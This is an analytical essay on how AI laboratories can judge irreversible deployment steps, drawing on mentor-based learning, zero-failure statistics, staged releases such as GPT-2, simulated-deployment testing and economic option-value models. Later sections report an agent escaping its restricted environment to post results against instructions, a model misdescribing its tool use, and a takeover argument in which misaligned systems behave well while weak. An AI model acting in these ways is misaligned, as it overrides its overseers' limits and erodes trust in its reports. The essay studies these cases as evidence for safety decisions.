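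The learner can also apply advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor recommended in one situation is almost as safe in a very similar one, and less reliably safe as the similarity weakens. Even with this assumption, they prove that in general a learner must keep asking about a steady share of its decisions or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough, in a precise sense, for the learner to pick up in a setting without catastrophes. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's performance then approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it has to ask about falls towards zero. A follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the result to environments where an action can permanently change which situations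 come later.

All these guarantees compare the learner with the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. The laboratory can easily find mentors for the agent's behaviour. A security engineer, for example, knows that the agent should not send a user's medical history to an employer. A therapist who has treated people with unhealthy attachments may recognise early warnings of some of the agent's effects. But nobody can yet advise from experience on whether ten years with the agent make for a good life, and the assumption about similar situations helps little when no familiar experience is similar enough.

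The first users could become mentors for later ones, but they would have to start without a mentor, and none of them could describe what living with the capability for ten years is like until they had done so.

The laboratory might still get useful advice from people who cannot judge the value of the experience, since the mentor in the proofs only has to know an acceptable action. Someone who doesn't know whether ten years with the agent would be good or bad can still recommend a hosted trial over publishing the weights, as long as waiting keeps the option to publish open. That advice avoids one catastrophe, but a learner that copies a mentor who always advises against publishing will never find out whether publishing would have been better. The proofs show only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor.

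### Asking an AI system for the missing value

Villiger denies that an AI system serving as the mentor could supply the missing value, even if it had no biases and drew the correct conclusions from whatever data exist. A laboratory might hope otherwise, since the system could read everything people have written about friendship, therapy and growing old.

To predict how much a person will value an outcome, a system needs data on how much other people valued it, on a scale that means the same for everyone. Such data are hard to get because the numbers decision theory uses for value have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures. Someone who does not know whether a thermometer uses Celsius or Fahrenheit cannot interpret a reading of 20 degrees without knowing its readings at two fixed points, such as where water freezes and boils. Villiger sees no equivalent points for comparing one person's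 values with another's. Ratings from "extremely disliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, the steps between ratings may not be equal, and liking an outcome is only part of valuing it.

A system could instead learn from what a person has written and done. Villiger discusses a proposal for software that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want, using the patient's emails and social media posts as well as data on similar patients. Similar software for decisions about parenthood might track how many baby videos a person watches, but it would still need a rule that connects watching videos with valuing parenthood. If the rule comes from other people, the prediction reflects the values of people like the user. If it comes from the user's own past, it cannot draw on any experience of being a parent.

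This dilemma is more serious for a prospective parent than for a laboratory. A laboratory wants to know how its users in general will respond, so a rule that holds for people like them would be enough. Someone who agrees with Pettigrew that other people's values can be evidence about one's own could also accept such a rule for a personal choice. But before the first release, the laboratory has no such rule for the personal agent. If thousands of people had lived with one for ten years, the next user might learn a good deal from software of this kind, whether or not Paul and Villiger would call the resulting choice rational.

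Villiger also considers a digital twin, a model trained on a person's own data that could "live through" a change and then talk about it. He objects that the twin only mimics someone who has had the experience, and that talking to a real parent who was once like the person would probably help them feel at least as connected to their future self.

The laboratory could build something similar by having its agent advise simulated users through ten simulated years. This would be a good test of how the agent behaves with a very long record, such as whether it starts to repeat old advice or confuse two quarrels. It would give only weak evidence about the agent's effects on people, because a simulated user's report of loneliness in year eight would be a prediction from existing text about people, most of whom never had such an adviser. It would give almost no evidence about what those effects are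 worth.

Villiger grants that AI can help people see more of a choice's possible outcomes. A laboratory could ask a system for 200 ways that life with the agent might go and have people judge which were plausible, since a system can propose outcomes that could never occur. Some of the plausible outcomes might merit their own rows in the decision table instead of remaining in the catch-all. People would still have to decide how good or bad each one would be.

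Whether a user's earlier or later values should count is, for Villiger, a normative question that no prediction can settle.

A laboratory can present AI forecasts in a way that keeps such questions visible. Ji proposes a standard called existential honesty, under which a system that advises on a life-changing decision should state what it cannot know, which values its advice assumes and which alternatives it makes harder to see. Confidence intervals would not be enough, because a system can report uncertainty about a number while treating the number's meaning as settled.

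Suppose a planning document predicts an average satisfaction of 7.2 out of 10 after ten years with the agent, give or take 0.4. The 0.4 might cover sampling error and errors in the model's predictions, but not the possibility that the agent had lowered what its users expected from life, which could produce the same 7.2. Ji would require the document to state whose standard the score uses and that nobody has yet lived with the agent for ten years. Ji also wants institutions to keep a lasting record of the assumptions behind such recommendations so that people can revisit them if the chosen course goes badly. Ji argues for this on moral grounds and offers no evidence that managers who read such warnings make better decisions.

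## What earlier deployments can show about the next one

A laboratory that has released AI systems before can also learn from how those releases went. It may reason that its earlier systems proved acceptable once people used them, so the next one will too. People make this kind of inference all the time, and it is often sound. A bakery that has sold the same loaf for ten years without making anyone ill has good reason to sell it tomorrow. The inference depends on four conditions:

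1. The next system is similar to the earlier ones.
2. People will use it in similar ways and on a similar scale.
3. Somebody would have noticed if the earlier systems had done harm.
4. The earlier cases were independent, so that one good result did not make the others nearly certain.

Suppose the laboratory in the running example has already released five chat assistants without serious trouble. Unlike them, the personal agent would remember its user for years, and people would ask it about their marriages as well as their emails. The laboratory counted complaints about the assistants, but someone who has slowly stopped calling her friends wouldn't think to report it. The same team trained all five in much the same way, so they probably share weaknesses. The five releases are decent evidence that the agent won't insult its users, but poor evidence of how ten years of its advice would affect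 them.

Scale matters because some harms arise only when many people use an agent. One example is the trouble that can arise between two sisters when each has an agent. If 1% of people use the agent and sisters choose independently, both sisters will have it in one pair out of 10,000. If half of all people use it, both will in one pair out of four.

### What a clean record proves

A surgeon who has performed an operation many times without a certain complication can't conclude that it never happens. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication's rate at about 3/n after n cases without it, as long as n is above 30. After 3,000 uses of an AI system without a particular failure, the upper limit for that failure's rate is about 3/3,000,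 or 0.1%.

The 3 comes from the failure rate at which a system would have about a 5% chance of a clean record. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in 3,000 uses is (1 − p)^3,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%, or 3 in 3,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

A laboratory usually wants to know whether the next batch of uses will go well. To calculate the chance of that, it needs a prior, which is how likely it thought each failure rate was before it saw any evidence. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of N uses in a row without a failure is 1/(N + 1). After n such uses, the chance of m more is therefore 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

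| Further uses after 3,000 clean ones | Chance that all of them go well |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 |

After 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the next 300 will also be free of failures, but hardly confident at all about the next 300,000. A laboratory therefore needs more than a trial on a few thousand people to justify offering a product to everyone.

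The 0.01 is also a poor forecast, because a uniform prior is too pessimistic for most products. Before any use, it implies a 50% chance that the first use will fail, and a laboratory that believed this would not begin. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the prior. It warns that uninformative priors and 95% limits, which people often choose to be careful, can make later predictions and decisions worse. For example, a laboratory that treated its 0.1% limit as the actual failure rate would put the chance of 300 more uses without a failure at 74%, and might then keep an older system that fails more often.

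### Release in steps

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses self-driving cars to show how evidence from each step of a release can determine the size of the next. American roads see about one death for every 100 million miles of driving, and a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least that safe. Driving that far before selling any cars is impractical. But the manufacturer may be able to show that a small fleet will probably get through the next year without an accident, and a year without one would then help justify a larger fleet.

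The assessor has to supply only one prior number, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Suppose the laboratory is 82% sure its agent has no fault that would make it send a user's secrets to a stranger, and that 3,000 uses have gone well. A fault that occurs once in 100 uses would almost certainly have appeared by now, while one that occurs once in 10 million would probably not appear in the next 3,000 either. The worst-case rate lies between these, at about one in 4,000. Such a fault has a 47% chance of not appearing in 3,000 uses and a 22% chance of not appearing in 6,000. The chance that the next 3,000 uses go well is therefore (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.22)/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.47), or about 95%.

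Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence a decision-maker needs for steps of different sizes. These are their figures for a 95% chance of no mishap during the step:

| Size of the next step, as a multiple of all past use | Prior confidence needed that there is no fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A laboratory that thinks its system has a 50% chance of being free of faults can still proceed by increasing total use by 20% at each step. It would need 26 steps to get from 3,000 uses to 300,000. A laboratory that started with an estimate of 82% could double total use at each step and get there in seven. Its risk of a mishap adds up over the steps, but the total can't exceed the initial 18% chance that the system has a fault. If a mishap occurs, the laboratory knows there is a fault and has to stop and find it.

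The bottom row shows the limit of the method. To be 95% confident about 100 times as much use as it has seen, a laboratory must already have been about 95% confident, so the clean record adds almost nothing to its confidence. Bishop and colleagues say their reasoning does not create evidence "out of thin air". Prior confidence can also be badly wrong, even after expensive checks. They mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

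Fast growth uses up the permitted step quickly. If the fleet stays the same size and the multiple is 5, two clean months support another ten. If the manufacturer adds cars at a steady rate, the same multiple covers only about 1.45 times the period so far, because the fleet drives more in later months. Popular AI products can grow faster. If total use doubles every month, five times the past use lasts about 2.6 months, however long the clean record is.

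These calculations also assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same, but AI companies update their models often. For self-driving cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods that partly address this problem by counting safe operation from before a change as evidence about the changed system. The methods require good reason to think the change was an improvement, which is hard to establish for a language model. Each change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked like an improvement, but the updated model was sycophantic.

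### Why a million sessions are not a million cases

The arithmetic above holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose one model has had a million sessions without a known disaster. By the rule of thumb, the failure rate is below 3 in a million. But every session ran the same model, so a fault that needs a particular trigger was present in all of them. If none of the sessions contained that trigger, the users had in effect repeated the same few tests. A new trick for misusing the model can then spread online and make thousands of sessions fail in one afternoon.

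*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies an assessor who isn't sure that tests are independent, with the protection system of a nuclear reactor as one example. Suppose the assessor sees a 50% chance that the system has no faults and a 10% chance that it is worse than required and the tests all repeat the first one. In either case the system will almost certainly pass every test, so more testing can't raise the assessor's confidence above about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The paper finds that confidence levels off in this way when the system might be free of faults. When the assessor rules that out, a long run of passed tests can eventually lower confidence, because it starts to look more like evidence that the tests were all alike.

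The right unit to count depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people each have 1,000 sessions with the personal agent, and the harm depends on the user's circumstances, such as a recent bereavement. Then there are 1,000 cases, and a clean record limits the rate to about 0.3% of users, not 3 in a million sessions. For a harm that takes years to develop, how long each person uses the agent matters too. Three thousand users for one month and 50 users for five years both give 3,000 months of use, but only the 50 could show what happens in the fourth year.

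Each earlier model counts as only one case in judging whether the next will be acceptable. If ten earlier models all proved acceptable, a uniform prior gives the next one a chance of 11/12, or 92%. The 95% upper limit on the share of unacceptable models is about 26%, since 0.74^10 is about 5%. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because a company usually reuses methods, data and tests from one model to the next. Ten good results from one company may reflect one good method, which could stop working at a larger scale.

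### GPT-2 as a staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it watched online forums and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions.

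OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums, only people discussing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical skill. OpenAI cited this minimal evidence of misuse as one reason for publishing the two largest versions.

This record only partly satisfied the four conditions. The versions were similar in design, and partners at Cornell University found that each increase in size added less to how hard the generated text was for people to detect, which suggested that the next increase would not make a dramatic difference. But the most capable users could have caused harm without being seen. Solaiman and colleagues say that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to monitor, and that their findings did not rule out misuse by these groups. Silence on public forums was good evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about intelligence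 agencies.

Because OpenAI was publishing weights, after each stage it could decide only whether to publish the next version. Even that decision was coming to matter less, because students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that motivated people could reproduce the model whether or not OpenAI released it.

A leak can also cut a company's staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted version in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. The paper also says that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A laboratory that plans to learn from a stage has to be able to keep the weights secure for that long.

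OpenAI now presents GPT-2 as an example of an approach it has abandoned, that of treating current systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 report and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this and has accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 report supports him, because it describes using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is close to what OpenAI recommends today.

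### Tests built from earlier conversations

Companies can now use earlier deployments more directly, by testing a new model on what people said to the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information, and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own. Another model checks these replies for new kinds of bad behaviour and counts the known kinds, and OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how often those kinds will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI repeats the counts on real conversations to check the forecasts.

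This reduces the problem of dissimilar use, because the test cases come from what people actually asked. It also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from ordinary use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports on 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving a user about a tool. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. The difficult prompts that OpenAI had been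 using for launch decisions gave the right prediction in 7 of the 13. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. This suggests that when a new model is much like the last, the last one's record is hard to improve on as a forecast. But a laboratory most needs warning of behaviour that will change, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

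The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because they can improve the simulation. However, the models they studied were closely related, and people used them in similar ways. A new kind of product could change what people ask for much more.

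OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure events that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing even one. OpenAI therefore still tests deliberately for specific disasters.

Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts, because companies usually can't share private conversations. To see what outsiders could do, OpenAI repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts with that much error may be good enough to find large problems, but a regulator that wanted the more accurate ones would have to rely on the company.

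This kind of test would show how the personal agent replies to things people have said to the laboratory's earlier assistants. It could reveal that the agent too readily advises people to leave their jobs. It couldn't include a conversation that draws on eight years of shared history, and because the simulation stops after one reply, it couldn't show what a user did with the advice.

### What a clean record missed in 2026

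During 2026, AI agents under test or in internal use reached systems outside the laboratories that ran them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller incident that shows more clearly why earlier experience had given little warning. OpenAI had told an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, to share some results only on an internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results.

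Earlier models had met similar barriers and stopped. They may have shown restraint, or they may have lacked the persistence or skill to get through. If earlier models had run a million tasks, met a barrier in 2,000 of them, and stopped every time, those 2,000 cases would put a similar model's break-out rate at no more than about 0.15% of barriers. But almost none of those cases would be relevant to a model that keeps trying for an hour.

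OpenAI had also developed its safeguards around earlier models. Many of them checked one action at a time, and in another incident the long-running model got around a security check by taking steps that could each look acceptable. The tests had a similar gap because OpenAI had designed them for models that worked over shorter periods.

OpenAI credits its decision to give the model to a limited group and monitor its use with allowing it to notice the problems and pause access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. In a replay of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention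 in the several weeks since.

That account is fair but limited, because OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and several weeks is a short record. In September another of its agents, still in training, got past restrictions on internet access. The trial with the long-running model also had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own. The method was a faster way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but with the same hour of persistence the model could have published something dangerous.

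### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI's general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, learn from how people use it, and improve the safeguards for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the case for this on the expectation that AI will progress through a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each how to make the next one safe. OpenAI had earlier expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. Releasing systems one at a time also gives society time to adapt.

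OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A company that had relied on theory alone would have spent much of its effort guarding against the wrong kinds of misuse.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) reject the inference for the most powerful systems. They argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to the book's supporting material, quoted in a comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers must align an AI (give it the aims they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and the alignment must still hold once it is that powerful. All the evidence from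 earlier deployments comes from systems that could not have won a conflict with humanity, and the first system that could win will be in a situation that none of them faced.

A good record before that point might mean that a system has good aims, or that it has bad aims and no chance of achieving them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's methods produce systems that would seize control if they could. If such systems behave well while they are weak, a clean record is equally likely either way, so the chance is still 20% after a billion sessions. Bishop and colleagues' steps don't help, because they assume the probability of failure stays the same from one use to the next.

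The best reply for OpenAI's side is that weak systems with bad aims would probably give themselves away. One might try to seize control with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger rivals later. Others might misjudge their chances or misbehave in small ways. If a company whose methods produced bad aims had a 50% chance of discovering this from its earlier systems, a clean record would lower the 20% probability of bad aims to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. Gradual progress would produce many intermediate systems, each giving the company another chance to notice. If each of five generations had an independent 30% chance of revealing the problem, a clean record across all five would lower the probability to about 4%.

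The commenter accepts that an early failed attempt could serve as a warning, but argues that being able to take over with 95% confidence is still a significantly new situation. A system's capability can grow smoothly while its options change abruptly, just as a prisoner slowly digging a tunnel has no way out until the last day. The five generations are also unlikely to be independent. If one model hides its aims well, successors built by the same methods may too, in which case four more clean releases add little evidence. A company that catches an attempt will train against it, which might correct the model's aims or only teach it to be more careful.

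Other critics object to the kind of evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer. The company Mechanize, in an essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, complains that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. This is a good objection to the book's confidence. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book, Yudkowsky and Soares present extinction as a predictable outcome. But the point about changed conditions doesn't make it certain that a system's aims are bad. Still, critics can't refute that point by citing safe releases, because we would expect safe releases even if it were true.

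Researchers can study the disputed probability directly by giving weaker systems an apparently real chance to break the rules unobserved and measuring how often they take it. The tests built from real conversations help because models seldom recognise them as tests. A model's good behaviour is better evidence when the model appeared to have a chance to misbehave. These tests still don't present the opportunity that matters most, and OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

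The personal agent could not take over the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is no reason for the laboratory to ignore what it learns from a small hosted trial. But if the laboratory later gave the agent control of its users' money, years of harmless advice would show little about how it would use that control.

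## Deciding whether to wait, try in part or commit

Even after running tests and trials and reviewing its earlier releases, a laboratory will often be unsure whether an irreversible step is a good one. It can take the step anyway, try the capability on a limited scale, or wait. The best choice depends mostly on how the laboratory would learn more.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the standard argument for waiting in the 1970s for decisions about developing land, which can destroy wilderness permanently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving wilderness now has an extra value, not included in today's expected values, if people may later learn how much it is worth to them. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests,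 and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The extra value is option value, or what a chooser gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Many economists call it quasi-option value because "option value" has an older meaning in economics, related to risk aversion. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

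Suppose the laboratory sees a 60% chance that publishing the personal agent's weights would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Waiting a year costs a tenth of whatever value there is, because users start later. (All numbers here are illustrative.)

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
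| Wait a year, learn which case is true, and publish only in the good one | 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 |

The option value is 3.6, the difference between the last two rows. If no news is coming, the laboratory should publish as long as the chance of the good outcome is above 50%. If the news will arrive within a year, waiting has option value, so the laboratory should publish now only if that chance is above 91%.

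*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails under some assumptions about how people trade present benefits against future ones. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some of the conclusions change when a planner can develop part of the land. A laboratory that can release its agent to just a thousand people also has the option of committing in part.

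### Whether every large change is irreversible

A common objection is that all large changes are irreversible, so the argument would always favor waiting, and in 1760 would have favored postponing the industrial revolution. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, concedes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and says that irreversibility remains poorly defined. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and how far they could undo it if they tried.

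The objection succeeds against arguments that rely on irreversibility alone. But the table's last row also requires that information that could change the decision arrive during the wait. Postponing the industrial revolution would have made sense only if people could have learned something about factories in the meantime, and it is hard to see how they could have learned much without building any.

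The same difficulty arises for the personal agent. If people can learn the value of ten years with the agent only by spending ten years with it, a laboratory that waits will still not know that value next year. It will then be in the table's middle row, where waiting would be worth 1.8 and publishing 2.

The laboratory could still discover some things through lab learning, such as whether the agent leaks secrets, but others would require learning by doing, through real use. Lab learning works well when a product behaves in a test much as it will in the world, which is why regulators rely on it for medicines and building materials. It works less well when the outcome depends on how people adjust. A school that tests a language model for a term may find that it makes essays hard to mark and leaves students unmotivated, yet miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

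### If learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the most developed economic argument for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They give the example of secondary schools that can't withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

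Society learns about the risk of a new technology from the years that pass without a disaster. In one numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. As it falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. If it improves faster, by 3.8% a year, they should wait almost 60 years.

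In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, partly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay at the start makes little difference. However, in their formula the first sectors switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18.

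Those decades depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The example starts with the two technologies equally good, so sectors gain nothing by switching in the first years. If the new technology started 22% better and improved by 2.6% a year, the first sectors would switch within two years under the same formula, though the last would still take about 35 years.

For the personal agent, the most important assumption is that the timing of a disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They accept that early adoption might help society learn, but leave this to future work. However, if nobody used a personal agent for twenty years, the absence of a disaster would teach people almost nothing about living with one.

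### If learning comes from use

Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in each.

- x is the share of possible adoption in the first period, from 0 to 1.
- b is the benefit of full adoption in one period.
- µ is the probability that the technology is harmful.
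- d is the damage that full adoption does in one period if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful technology.
- δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, the share of the population that receives it. Releasing it to half of the population would then give a 50% chance of discovering the harm. If the planner discovers no harm by the second period, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from µ to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx). With µ = 0.30 and x = 0.5, it falls to about 0.18.

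The following results use b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. A planner who can't learn anything should adopt if b is greater than µd, which here means µ is below 0.33.

Now suppose the planner can learn and can also reverse adoption. Full adoption is worth b − µd in the first period and reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. In the second period the planner keeps a safe technology, worth b, and drops a harmful one. The total is

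b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 1.9 − 3.9µ,

which is positive as long as µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 0.49. At µ = 0.40, for instance, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.54 in the second. The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator of this cutoff, which would raise it to 0.90. That can't be right, because at µ = 0.60 the total is already −0.44.

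If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand it in the second period but can't reduce it. Its total value then has these parts:

- In the first period, adoption is worth x(b − µd).
- With probability µx, the planner discovers harm and is stuck with a share x of a harmful technology, worth x(b − d).
- Otherwise the planner moves to full adoption. Weighted by its probability, this is worth (1 − µx)b − µ(1 − x)d, because the technology is harmful but undetected with probability µ(1 − x).

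Multiplying the second-period parts by δ and adding everything together gives

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The part before the plus sign is what adoption would be worth if the planner never learned anything, and the rest is the value of learning. Learning helps only if the technology is harmful (µ), the planner discovers this (x), and some of the population has not yet adopted it (1 − x). The value of learning is therefore zero if nobody uses the technology or if everyone is already committed to it.

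To find the best x, set the slope of V to zero:

b − µd + δµ(d − b)(1 − 2x) = 0, so x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)).

The planner should adopt fully when the formula gives 1 or more, which happens if µ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or 0.21.

| Probability of harm | Best x without learning | Best x with learning | Total value with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
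| 0.35 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimistic planner, who would adopt the technology fully if learning were impossible, should hold some adoption back. A slightly pessimistic planner, who in that case would not adopt it at all, should try it on nearly half of the population.

This stops being worthwhile at about µ = 0.375, where the best total falls to zero. The manuscript puts the upper limit at 0.42, but above about 0.375 the result is worse than never adopting. At µ = 0.40, for example, the formula for x gives 0.36, with a total of −0.09. The manuscript also prints a different expression for x, which gives 0.77 at µ = 0.30, but its later statement of the marginal return to adoption leads to the formula above.

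Gans's main claims still hold after these corrections, but some are weaker. Gans (2025) says in the abstract of the journal version that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. With these numbers, learning makes adoption worthwhile for planners who put the probability of harm between 0.33 and 0.49 if adoption is reversible, but only between 0.33 and 0.375 if it is not. A planner who thinks a harmful outcome is as likely as a good one should not adopt in either case.

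### What a pause has to deliver

The same model shows how much a pause would have to teach. Suppose µ = 0.30, adoption is irreversible, and the planner spends the first period testing the technology in a laboratory. Call the chance that the tests reveal an existing harm λ. The planner adopts in the second period unless the tests reveal one, so waiting is worth

0.9 × [(1 − 0.3λ) − 3 × 0.3(1 − λ)] = 0.09 + 0.54λ.

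Adopting fully at once is worth 0.19, so waiting is better if λ is above about 0.19. Adopting in part is worth 0.28, and waiting is better than that only if λ is above about 0.35. So a pause can be the best choice even if it would probably miss the harm, but tests with a 10% chance of finding the harm wouldn't justify the delay.

These thresholds would change with the benefit, the damage and the length of the delay. But a laboratory that proposes a pause should be able to give a rough value for λ and justify it.

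### How many users a trial needs

In Gans's model, releasing a technology to 1% of people gives only a 1% chance of discovering harm, which is a large part of why the model favours wide adoption. Real trials can detect harm much more reliably. If an agent harms one user in ten within a year, a year-long trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly include many victims, whether the population is a million or a billion.

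*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a more flexible assumption. A trial is certain to be informative once it reaches some number of users, κ, and a smaller trial with n users is informative with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is below 1. Each additional user therefore raises the probability by less than the one before. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, then 100 users give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance.

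If a small trial in Gans's example takes up the first period and has that 50% chance of revealing harm, it is worth about 0.09 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.36 at µ = 0.30, even if the testers gain nothing. That is nearly twice the value of immediate full adoption, and more than the 0.28 from releasing the technology to 59% of the population.

Some harms don't appear in a small trial, however carefully the laboratory runs it. They may arise when two sisters each have an agent, or when an employer expects every applicant to have one. For these harms, κ may be close to the whole population, a case Guerreiro and colleagues allow for. The laboratory would then learn little from 2,500 scattered users. It might learn more from a trial in one town or one large firm, where most people could have the agent.

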